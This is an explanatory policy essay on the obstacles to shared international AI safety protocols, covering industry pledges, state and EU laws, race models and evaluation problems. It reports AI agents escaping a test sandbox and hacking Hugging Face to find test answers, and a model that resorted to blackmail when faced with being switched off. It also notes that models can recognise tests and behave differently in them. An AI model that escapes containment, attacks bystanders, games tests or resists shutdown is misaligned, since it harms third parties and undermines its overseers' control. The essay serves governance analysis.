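# Why shared international safety protocols for AI have been hard to establish, and what the public sector can add

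## What a shared safety protocol is, and what exists so far

A shared safety protocol for artificial intelligence is a set of rules that several developers or states agree to follow when they build, test and release AI systems. Most proposals concern frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build these models. Before the first international summit on their safety, in November 2023, the British government listed misuse, loss of control and harm to society among the risks. The basic case for shared rules is that any of these can spread well beyond the company that built the model and the country where it operates.

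As of December 2026, no shared safety protocol binds the leading developers in the leading countries. Companies have published policies and signed pledges, governments have issued declarations and guidance, and California and the European Union have passed laws. How close any of these comes to a shared protocol depends on what a complete one would have to contain.

### Five questions a protocol has to settle

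A working protocol has to be more exact than "release only safe models," a rule two companies could both claim to follow while doing opposite things. It has to settle five questions. The first four draw on the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a menu of practices published five days before the summit.

1. What do evaluators measure? An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Developers have to agree on which abilities to test for (breaking into computer networks without human help, say) and on how to run the test. Otherwise nobody can compare their results.
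2. Where is the threshold? A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which the developer must add safeguards or halt. The UK government wanted thresholds so specific that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met one. It also suggested a lower buffer threshold, to make the dangerous one harder to overshoot.
3. What must the developer do on reaching it? The developer commits in advance to particular safeguards, prepares to pause if they are not in place, and tells the authorities. The advance commitment matters because a company with a finished model and a launch date has strong reasons to find its existing safeguards good enough.
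4. Who checks? The company's own staff can, or a government body, or an external evaluator or auditor, which is a body outside the company that tests its models or checks its safety controls. Verification is the general word for checking that a company or state is doing what it agreed to do.
5. What follows a breach? Possible answers include a fine, a public finding, an order to withdraw the model, or nothing. The UK government's menu carried no obligations, so a company that ignored it broke nothing.

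The UK government also warned that the science of evaluation was too young for fixed tests to catch every risk. It advised developers to weigh other evidence as well, such as expert forecasts and unexpected results from exploratory testing. That advice is sensible, but it makes it harder to meet the requirement that observers agree, since two honest people can read the same forecast differently.

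### Four kinds of text that go by the name of standards

The word "standards" covers at least four kinds of text in this field, and they answer different questions from the list.

A statement of principles declares shared aims. A current example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American companies signed in September 2026 ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: the company's own monitoring, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a committee of the board. The signatories thus agreed on who checks, but not on any threshold or penalty, and President Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding.

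A safety framework is a company's own published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls its version the Preparedness Framework. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that an upcoming OpenAI model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for autonomous cyberattacks, and that the company had paused some internal work on it until it had stronger security controls. In this case, the framework had a measure, a threshold and an action, and they had some effect. Its weakness is that OpenAI's own committees review whether the company follows it, and the company can change the thresholds. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned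 promises to pause.

A technical standard is a detailed written specification that a recognised standards organisation has adopted. For accidents during the training and testing of frontier models, the nearest current text is a set of ten practices from October 2026, written by three US agencies: the National Security Agency, the civilian cyber-defence agency CISA, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The practices are agency guidance, not strictly a standard. They concern AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks of many steps on their own. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, they cover agents that act without instruction and get round their operators' controls. Under the practices, developers should watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, confirm containment before the agents resume work, and notify the government.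 These steps set out fairly fully what a developer must do, but they are voluntary, so nobody has to check compliance and a breach has no consequences.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, is the first US state law on frontier models. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties if they do not. The law requires little measurement. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, it prescribes no particular standards, and developers need only explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risks, defined as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, every three months or, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, on "another reasonable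 schedule" that the developer specifies. The law does not require outside auditors. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it, had included annual third-party audits in an earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

SB 53 therefore lets the state punish a company for breaking safety commitments that the company itself wrote in its framework. The first public dispute of this kind came within weeks. In February, Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog group's allegation that OpenAI had released a model in breach of its own safety plan. OpenAI said it had complied. In August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee responsible for the law, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

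### The July 2026 testing incident

An accident at OpenAI in July 2026 tested several of these texts at once. The company was internally evaluating how well its models could hack. To see their full ability, it switched off the filters that normally block such activity and relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to contain the models. Agents built on OpenAI's models got out of the sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a public platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. No human had told them to leave the sandbox or attack another company. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local.

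Avcioglu (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* that the intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July, and that OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, informed Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public on 21 July. By then Hugging Face had found the intrusion and stopped it without help. Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, that it had reported the attack to law enforcement and did not know which model was behind it.

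A shared protocol would first have had to deal with containment. No shared rule set how strong the sandbox had to be when OpenAI tested the models' hacking skill with the filters off. Such a rule might set a level of isolation, require someone to attack the sandbox before the models go in, and limit how long unexpected activity can go unnoticed. In this case OpenAI took six days from the end of the intrusion to notice it. It has since promised stricter network limits and more isolated test environments, but those are one company's choices, and models from Anthropic, Google and Meta have also reached outside systems during tests. Henrys reported in *Advanced AI models went rogue and hacked startup in 'unprecedented incident'* that Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, doubted in July that laboratories or government evaluators could yet contain, monitor and disclose such escapes.

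Besides a threshold for capabilities, the protocol would have needed one for events, to settle what sort of accident a developer must report. Existing laws set this threshold badly. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) compared the incident with the definition of a "critical safety incident" that California shares with New York and Illinois, whose laws take effect in 2027. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, from bodily injury upwards. The fourth requires that a model deceived its developer to subvert controls, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought the first two conditions arguable and the last very hard to meet. A California official later told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold".

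The European Union's AI Act was little clearer. It defines a serious incident in terms of death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that the European Commission has interpreted the term to include cybersecurity breaches, but only in non-binding guidance.

Several people have proposed widening the range of events that developers must report. In GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Zaheed Kara recommends that developers report near misses, and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models under training or evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The objection is that wider rules would produce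 too many reports. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, says the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Arnold and Llerena reasonably suggest asking for brief reports on a wide class of events and keeping the heavy paperwork for a narrow one.

Of the actions a protocol can require, notifying those affected is the simplest to write down and the most neglected. California's deadlines (15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury) apply to reports to the state. Companies have largely decided for themselves how quickly to notify victims. OpenAI told Hugging Face within a day of detecting the activity. Fischer and Presta write that when an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government statistics portal, the company waited a month to tell the government and then sent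 an email to a general public inbox.

A report to an authority needs a named recipient and minimum contents. Existing state laws require little more than the date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena would want to know how hard the sandbox was to escape, what prompts and incentives the models had, how long detection took, and whether earlier incidents should have served as a warning. The California Legislature exempted incident reports from the state's public records law, so other developers may learn nothing even from an accident that must be reported. In October the White House said that developers must immediately disclose incidents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a reporting process that officials were still designing.

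OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to conduct an outside review. Much of what the public knows comes from that review. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited the investigators to 18 days of activity ending on 13 July, although it had noticed irregularities in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well it had investigated. An outside review whose scope the company sets is better than none, but it cannot settle whether the company behaved properly. Kara's brief calls for requiring independent investigations in serious cases.

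Consequences have been slow and uncertain. US computer crime law requires proof of intentional access without authorisation, which is hard to show when no person sent the agents in. California's attorney general has announced an investigation. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly sales, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that it was planning formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information. Some lawyers hold that the AI Act does not cover models still being tested, while a Commission official argues that it applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The timing raises another legal doubt, because the Commission's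 AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models only on 2 August, about three weeks after the intrusion, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

### Attempts at common rules, 2023 to December 2026

Of the attempts so far, only the laws of California and the European Union carry penalties, and each applies only within its own jurisdiction. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, though the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found the details of how they use this agreement unclear. The two leading states, the United States and China, have only a dialogue, in which the United States has proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents (Lim and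 Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

| Date | Attempt | Signatories or scope | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jul 2023 | Voluntary commitments to the White House | Seven US companies at first | No |
| Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration, UK summit | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | No |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul summit | 16 companies at first | No |
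| Feb 2025 | Paris summit statement | About 60 countries, including China; the US and UK declined | No |
| 2025 | Frontier Model Forum information-sharing agreement | Member companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | No public enforcement |
| Jul 2025 | EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Companies that choose to sign, including Anthropic and OpenAI | Voluntary, under a binding law |
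| Jan 2026 | California's SB 53 takes effect | Large frontier developers | Yes, civil penalties |
| Aug 2026 | EU AI Act rules on general-purpose models become enforceable | Developers operating in the EU | Yes, fines up to 3% of sales |
| Sep 2026 | US–China AI dialogue | The two governments | No |
| Sep 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Six US companies | No |
| Oct 2026 | US agencies' ten incident practices | No signatories; addressed to frontier developers | No |

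## Competition between developers

Almost every attempt in the table above relies on companies keeping promises that take time and money to keep. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written at OpenAI, lists the costs: staff and computing power for tests, limits on what the product may do, lost revenue from systems the company decides not to build, and delay. Delay matters because the first company to market can win customers who are slow to switch, and can secure scarce chips, data and researchers before its rivals do. A company whose managers want safety may still decide that it cannot afford to be the only careful one.

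### A two-developer example

The numbers here are illustrative. Developers A and B compete for a prize worth 100, and each can test its model fully or cut its testing short. Each cell gives A's expected return first, then B's.

| | B tests fully | B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | 45, 45 | 0, 60 |
| **A cuts testing** | 60, 0 | 15, 15 |

The returns add up to less than 100 because testing costs something and an accident can destroy the prize for both developers. The total drops from 90 to 60 to 30 as testing gets worse.

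If B tests fully, A earns 45 by testing fully and 60 by cutting its testing. If B cuts, A earns nothing by testing fully and 15 by cutting. A therefore earns 15 more by cutting, whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both cut and earn 15 each, when they could have earned 45 each by testing fully. This happens even though neither is reckless or wrong about the danger. Promising each other to test fully does not help, because either one still gains 15 by breaking the promise.

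An expected penalty above 15 makes testing the better choice whatever the rival does. With an expected penalty of 20, for example, cutting returns 40 and testing returns 45 if the rival tests. If the rival cuts, cutting returns minus 5 and testing returns 0. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of detecting a breach, so if inspectors catch one breach in four, the fine has to exceed 60.

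The penalty also has to apply to both developers. If only A faces it, A tests, B cuts testing, and A earns nothing. A law that covers companies in one jurisdiction but not their rivals elsewhere has this problem.

### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a more general model of the problem at Oxford University. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. The model has five variables:

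- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
- µ is the importance of skill. When µ is large, a team gains little by skimping on precautions.
- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At 0 it does not care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

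Each team's score is c − s, so precautions lower it, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that slightly lowers its safety level s raises its chance of winning by the size of that cut divided by µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, where e is the enmity between teams. The cut also slightly raises the risk of disaster in the one race out of n that the team would have won anyway, where n is the number of teams. If µ is at least e × n, every team chooses full safety. Otherwise every team settles at s = µ / (e × n), where the gain and the loss balance, so safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises.

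Disaster usually becomes more likely as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take more risks to compensate. If everyone's capability is public, the risk depends on the gap between the top two teams. The leader chooses a level of safety equal to its lead divided by e, so a leader with a close rival takes almost no precautions. The following probabilities of disaster come from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, with µ = 2 and e = 1.

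| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Both results have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams reduce the risk, because a weak team that skimps on safety is then less likely to win. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is about 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. This exception offers little reassurance because it appears where the risk is already small. When skill matters little and enmity is low, public knowledge of everyone's capability can be safer than private knowledge, though having no knowledge at all is never worse than either.

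The result on information is awkward for a shared protocol, which needs companies to disclose things to one another. But the dangerous information in the model is about who is ahead, and a protocol mostly requires companies to disclose whether they ran their tests and kept their safeguards in place. These two kinds of information are hard to separate in practice, because a published evaluation of an AI system's abilities also shows rivals how far along the company is.

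The model has a single finish line and no customers, courts or regulators. Askell and colleagues doubt that AI has such a finish line and think it may be a perpetual race to stay ahead. They also point out that later entrants do better in many industries, because they can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If being first is worth little, companies have less reason to skimp on safety. However, their analysis covers only the more pessimistic case, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

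### When cooperation pays

Askell and colleagues argue that cooperation can be made rational. A company should cooperate if it expects a higher return from cooperating than from defecting, given how likely it thinks its rival is to cooperate. Five things help: more trust that the rival will cooperate, a larger gain when both cooperate, a smaller loss when only the rival defects, a smaller gain from defecting alone, and a worse outcome when both defect.

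In the two-developer example, if p is the probability that B will test, A can expect a return of 45p from testing and 60p + 15(1 − p), or 45p + 15, from cutting corners. Cutting corners is ahead by 15 at every value of p, so trust alone cannot help until the returns change. Suppose customers avoid a company that cuts corners, and its return from cutting corners while its rival tests falls from 60 to 40. Testing is then the better choice for A if it is more than 75% sure that B will test. If some customers also stay with the careful company, so that it earns 10 instead of 0 when its rival cuts corners, the threshold falls to 50%. With these returns, the companies have a reason to build trust, for example by letting outsiders see their tests.

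Companies already have incentives to make their products safe, but Askell and colleagues think these are weaker in AI. Unsafe products lose customers, injured people sue, and scandals bring regulation. Pharmaceutical companies race to market, but they do not generally race to the bottom on safety, because regulation, liability and buyers have made them bear more of the cost of their failures. Buyers of an AI system can hardly judge its safety, and the company may misjudge it too. Much of the harm falls on people who never bought the product. A large enough disaster would also cost more than any company or insurer could pay, so a company has little financial reason to worry about the losses it couldn't cover.

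The July 2026 incident supports both sides. The victim, Hugging Face, was a bystander to OpenAI's test, and authorities were still investigating in December. But Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the breach led OpenAI to pause model training before any authority ordered it to. OpenAI later chose to pause some internal work on Astra as well. So a company can pause on its own for a while after an incident. It is less clear whether it would stop over a danger that has not yet hurt anyone, with a rival close behind.

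Companies also deal with each other repeatedly, so a company that breaks an agreement this year can expect others to break theirs next year. Askell and colleagues therefore think a single-round analysis is too pessimistic. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, lists the conditions that the standard theorems on repeated games require: patient players, a game without a known end, and actions that everyone can observe. AI development clearly falls short on the last condition, because much of the testing happens in private. The first two are also in doubt if a company believes that automated AI research will soon give the leader a lasting advantage.

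### What became of the promises

The first large set of commitments came from the White House in 2023. Fifteen companies signed that year, and Apple followed in 2024. The eight commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting unreleased model weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could copy), and sharing information about risks.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

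The average score was 53%, and scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies 41%. The companies did worst on the security of model weights, where eleven of them scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average there as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results section, but the scores they report for individual companies fit the lower figure.

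These scores measure what companies disclosed, not what they did. A company with excellent security may keep quiet about it for good reason. Some promises also made little sense for some signatories, such as those that mostly do not develop models. And the study cannot show whether a company acted because of the commitment or would have done so anyway.

Even so, the pattern across indicators roughly fits the two-developer example. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. The White House had set up no way to monitor any of this.

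The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, were more demanding. The text, as reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), required each signatory to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how the company would keep the risk below them, and describe what it would do if it reached one. Signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep the risk below the threshold, and this promise was not conditional on what rivals did.

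Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which tracks published frameworks, listed 12 in December 2025, ten months after the deadline. Six signatories had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The 60% of signatories that delivered include the largest American developers, and most of the rest are Chinese or smaller companies.

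Companies have found it easier to publish safety frameworks than to make strong commitments in them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. They acknowledge that this is a severe standard for a young industry. However, a company that combined the best practices of all its peers would score 54%. At least one company already accepts each of those commitments, so they are not impossible, but no company accepts them all. For the most costly steps, such as a pause, most companies used wording like "may consider" or "as appropriate".

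### Safeguards that depend on rivals

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) for the research institute GovAI, describes clauses in several companies' safety frameworks that let a company lower its safeguards if a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards. These clauses make some sense, because if anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, strict safeguards on a second model prevent little of the harm. But Stelling and colleagues warn that they could weaken standards across the industry. Once one developer cuts its safeguards, the clauses allow others to do the same, and each can truthfully report that it added almost no risk.

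According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version was broader, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer without equivalent safeguards had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds or was about to. In that case the company would also press the US government to act. These clauses were not prominent, and many readers took the policy to be a firm promise to stop.

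PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the 2023 wording of Anthropic's safety policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that has no such promise.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others go on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do research at the frontier. The company had not yet been in this situation, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three more reasons. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous, so it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. The political climate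 had turned against regulation. Some safeguards in the old policy might also be impossible for a single company, because the security needed to keep the most capable states from stealing a model would probably require help from national security agencies.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It kept the safeguards that were already in place. Most of the stronger ones moved to the list of recommendations. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations:

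1. It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then hold back until it has a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead.
2. It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It will then hold back until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

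The first is close to what Armstrong and colleagues derived for a race in which all developers know how far along the others are, since the leader takes precautions only as far as its lead allows. The second is a weak conditional offer to cooperate. A single careless competitor releases Anthropic from it, and so does a secretive one, because Anthropic would lack the strong evidence the offer requires.

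Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later partly accepted it. They think the collective action problem is real, and that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They also welcome the regular risk reports that the new policy requires. Their main concern was that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also regret that a report that finds a high risk and then justifies going ahead will not show governments and rivals that a company takes the danger seriously, as halting its own work would. They fear that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the reports. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments, but would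 rather it break them openly than silently later.

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a harsher statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." The Indian business daily Mint reports that the signatories include the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and people who want AI to advance faster. The signatories object to the dropped promise, and the Center also accuses Anthropic of trying to weaken bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight.

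Anthropic's argument soundly explains why a company might not pause alone, but every other developer can use it too. It leads logically to a call for rules that bind them all, and Williams and Freund think Anthropic has pushed for such rules less hard than the argument requires. If they are right, that matters more than the dropped promise. Dropping it is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which Anthropic signed. However, the Seoul text lets signatories revise their approach if they publish their reasons, which Anthropic did.

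### Would the companies slow down together?

If competition stops companies from slowing down alone, they should still favour slowing down together, and in 2026 they said they did. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) reports that on 4 June Anthropic proposed a globally coordinated agreement to pause or slow the development of new frontier models. On 28 July employees of several leading developers published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. According to Willison (2026), the letter had 1,324 signatures by 2 August, including those of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The consultancy SmarterX noted that OpenAI and Anthropic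 both officially endorsed it.

The signers wrote that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any single laboratory from slowing down. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that week that pacing development was "in everyone's interest." Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers wanted tools for slowing down if that ever became necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

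In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published on 4 September, the legislators behind the state laws on frontier AI called on all frontier laboratories to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. Later that month Amodei called for a slowdown. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI backed him, as Axios reported in its December article *AI leaders beg*.

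By early December the companies had not agreed on a joint slowdown. The chief executives may still have been sincere. In the two-developer example both sides prefer 45 each to 15 each, so both would gladly sign a letter in favour of testing, yet both would keep cutting their own testing until something bound the other. Supporting a joint slowdown commits a company to nothing while the slowdown remains hypothetical. The statements do show that the leading companies see their situation as a collective action problem, so nobody has to persuade them that they would gain from a common rule.

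Before its shares began trading on 19 November, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, Anthropic told investors about a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of its model Claude helps build the next, Mint reports. The company was presenting automated development as a competitive advantage, although its chief executive had asked the government to help pace it. Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the US stock market is at stake, and reports a fear that an American slowdown would give the lead to China, where open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) are closing the gap.

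A joint slowdown would also tend to preserve the companies' current ranking, which suits the leaders better than those behind them. Antitrust law limits what competitors may agree on, so the companies could not simply arrange a slowdown among themselves. The July signers turned to the US government for the tools to do so, and in November Amodei outlined legislation.

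## No agreed way to measure whether a model is safe

A penalty for cutting tests can deter developers only if an inspector can show that they cut them. Anthropic's offer to hold back a model while its rivals do the same also depends on evidence about how safe the rivals' models are. Both require measurements that different parties can repeat. A speed limit works partly because a driver's speedometer and a police radar give roughly the same number. If two competent testers get different results for the same AI model, the developer can cite whichever suits it, and nobody can prove a breach.

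### From a feared harm to a decision

Suppose a government fears that a model will let an unskilled criminal shut down a hospital's computers. Nobody can test for that directly, so the tester chooses a proxy, such as 100 hacking exercises. The model solves 50 of them. The developer compares that score with a threshold and decides whether to release the model, add safeguards or stop. An error at any step carries through to the decision.

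A safety test may measure the wrong thing. Hacking exercises usually have a known solution and no defenders, whereas someone attacking a hospital would face untidy systems and staff who may notice the intrusion. Anthropic gave another example in a post on safety testing, which Ryan summarised in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. A model that refuses every question about suicide does very well on a test that counts refusals, but it fails a user in crisis who needs to be directed to human help.

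Tests of how a model behaves have a similar weakness. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, criticised many of the tests used to detect "scheming", meaning a model's secret pursuit of aims its developers did not intend. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the institute found that many relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses and control conditions. In an experiment that year, Anthropic researchers gave models a fictional user's emails, which showed that he planned to switch the model off and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him. The researchers had designed the scenario to produce blackmail by closing off the model's other options. An experiment like this shows that a model can resort to blackmail, but it does not measure how often that happens in ordinary use, and a safety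 threshold needs that rate.

The score also depends on choices that look minor. Anthropic warned that results can change with the order of the answer options or with whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended. The number of attempts matters even more. A model that solves each exercise on half its tries scores 50% if the tester allows one try and about 88% if the tester allows three and counts any success. Both are fair tests, since a real attacker can try again but may get caught.

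Test scores also vary by chance. If a model's true success rate is 50%, its score on 100 exercises will fall between about 40 and 60 in 95% of runs, so two honest testers could put it on opposite sides of a threshold of 55. Narrowing that range to between 48 and 52 would take about 2,400 exercises. Anthropic recommends that testers report this uncertainty and record their settings so that others can repeat the test. After incidents of its own, it has also temporarily stopped running many tests that give models internet access. This precaution is sensible, but it makes testing less realistic, because a real attacker would have internet access.

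A threshold stops being useful when models solve nearly every exercise in a test, because the score can no longer show how far past the threshold they are. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), this has happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether a model can automate AI research. Models can also recognise many tests and behave differently in them, so a model that scores on the safe side of a threshold may still cross it in use.

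The developer can also change the thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, both changed since the previous report. The new ones may be better, but an outsider who compares the two reports is no longer comparing the models against the same thresholds.

### Joint tests by government institutes

Governments could find out how much a test result depends on the tester by running the same test on the same model, and several have tried. By August 2024 Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Canada had set up AI safety institutes, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024). The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco that November. Its founding members were those five countries plus Australia, France, Kenya, South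 Korea and the European Union. China was not a founding member, but *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025), a report from a Chinese-based programme, counts the network's joint testing among the useful national efforts on AI governance.

The network ran three exercises in its first year:

1. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They looked at its general academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts when answering from a text they had supplied. This was a pilot.
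2. In early 2025 Singapore led a test of the safeguards on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The participants used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick the model out of its safeguards. Both an AI model and human reviewers graded the answers.
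3. In July 2025 the members tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. They used both open-weight and closed models, with tasks from public benchmarks.

The second exercise is the most informative about repeatability. The safeguards varied in strength with the language and the type of harm, and the graders varied in reliability. A developer that tests only in English may therefore certify a model whose safeguards are weaker in Telugu. If an AI grader is also less reliable in Telugu, a regulator using it to test in that language may miss the weakness.

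In the third exercise, the participants deliberately focused on how to test agents more than on how the models performed. That was reasonable for such a new kind of test, but it shows how far the institutes were from checking models against a common limit. The models in the first two exercises were also open-weight, so they were easy to share. To repeat a test on an unreleased frontier model, several governments would need access that the developer may not want to give.

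In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name leaves out the word "safety" and describes the work fairly accurately. In early 2026 the network published papers on the methods of its second and third exercises.

Even a perfectly repeatable test may predict little about how a model behaves in use. The International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published in February 2026, calls this problem the "evaluation gap". It found that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice, so developers may miss dangerous abilities.

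OpenAI measured one such gap in *How we measure alignment*, which compared how often models respected warnings in tests and in real use. Models that often reason about what a test is for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what many people would expect. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for ranking models. But setting a threshold also requires the tests to measure the rate accurately, and the rates differed between tests and real use.

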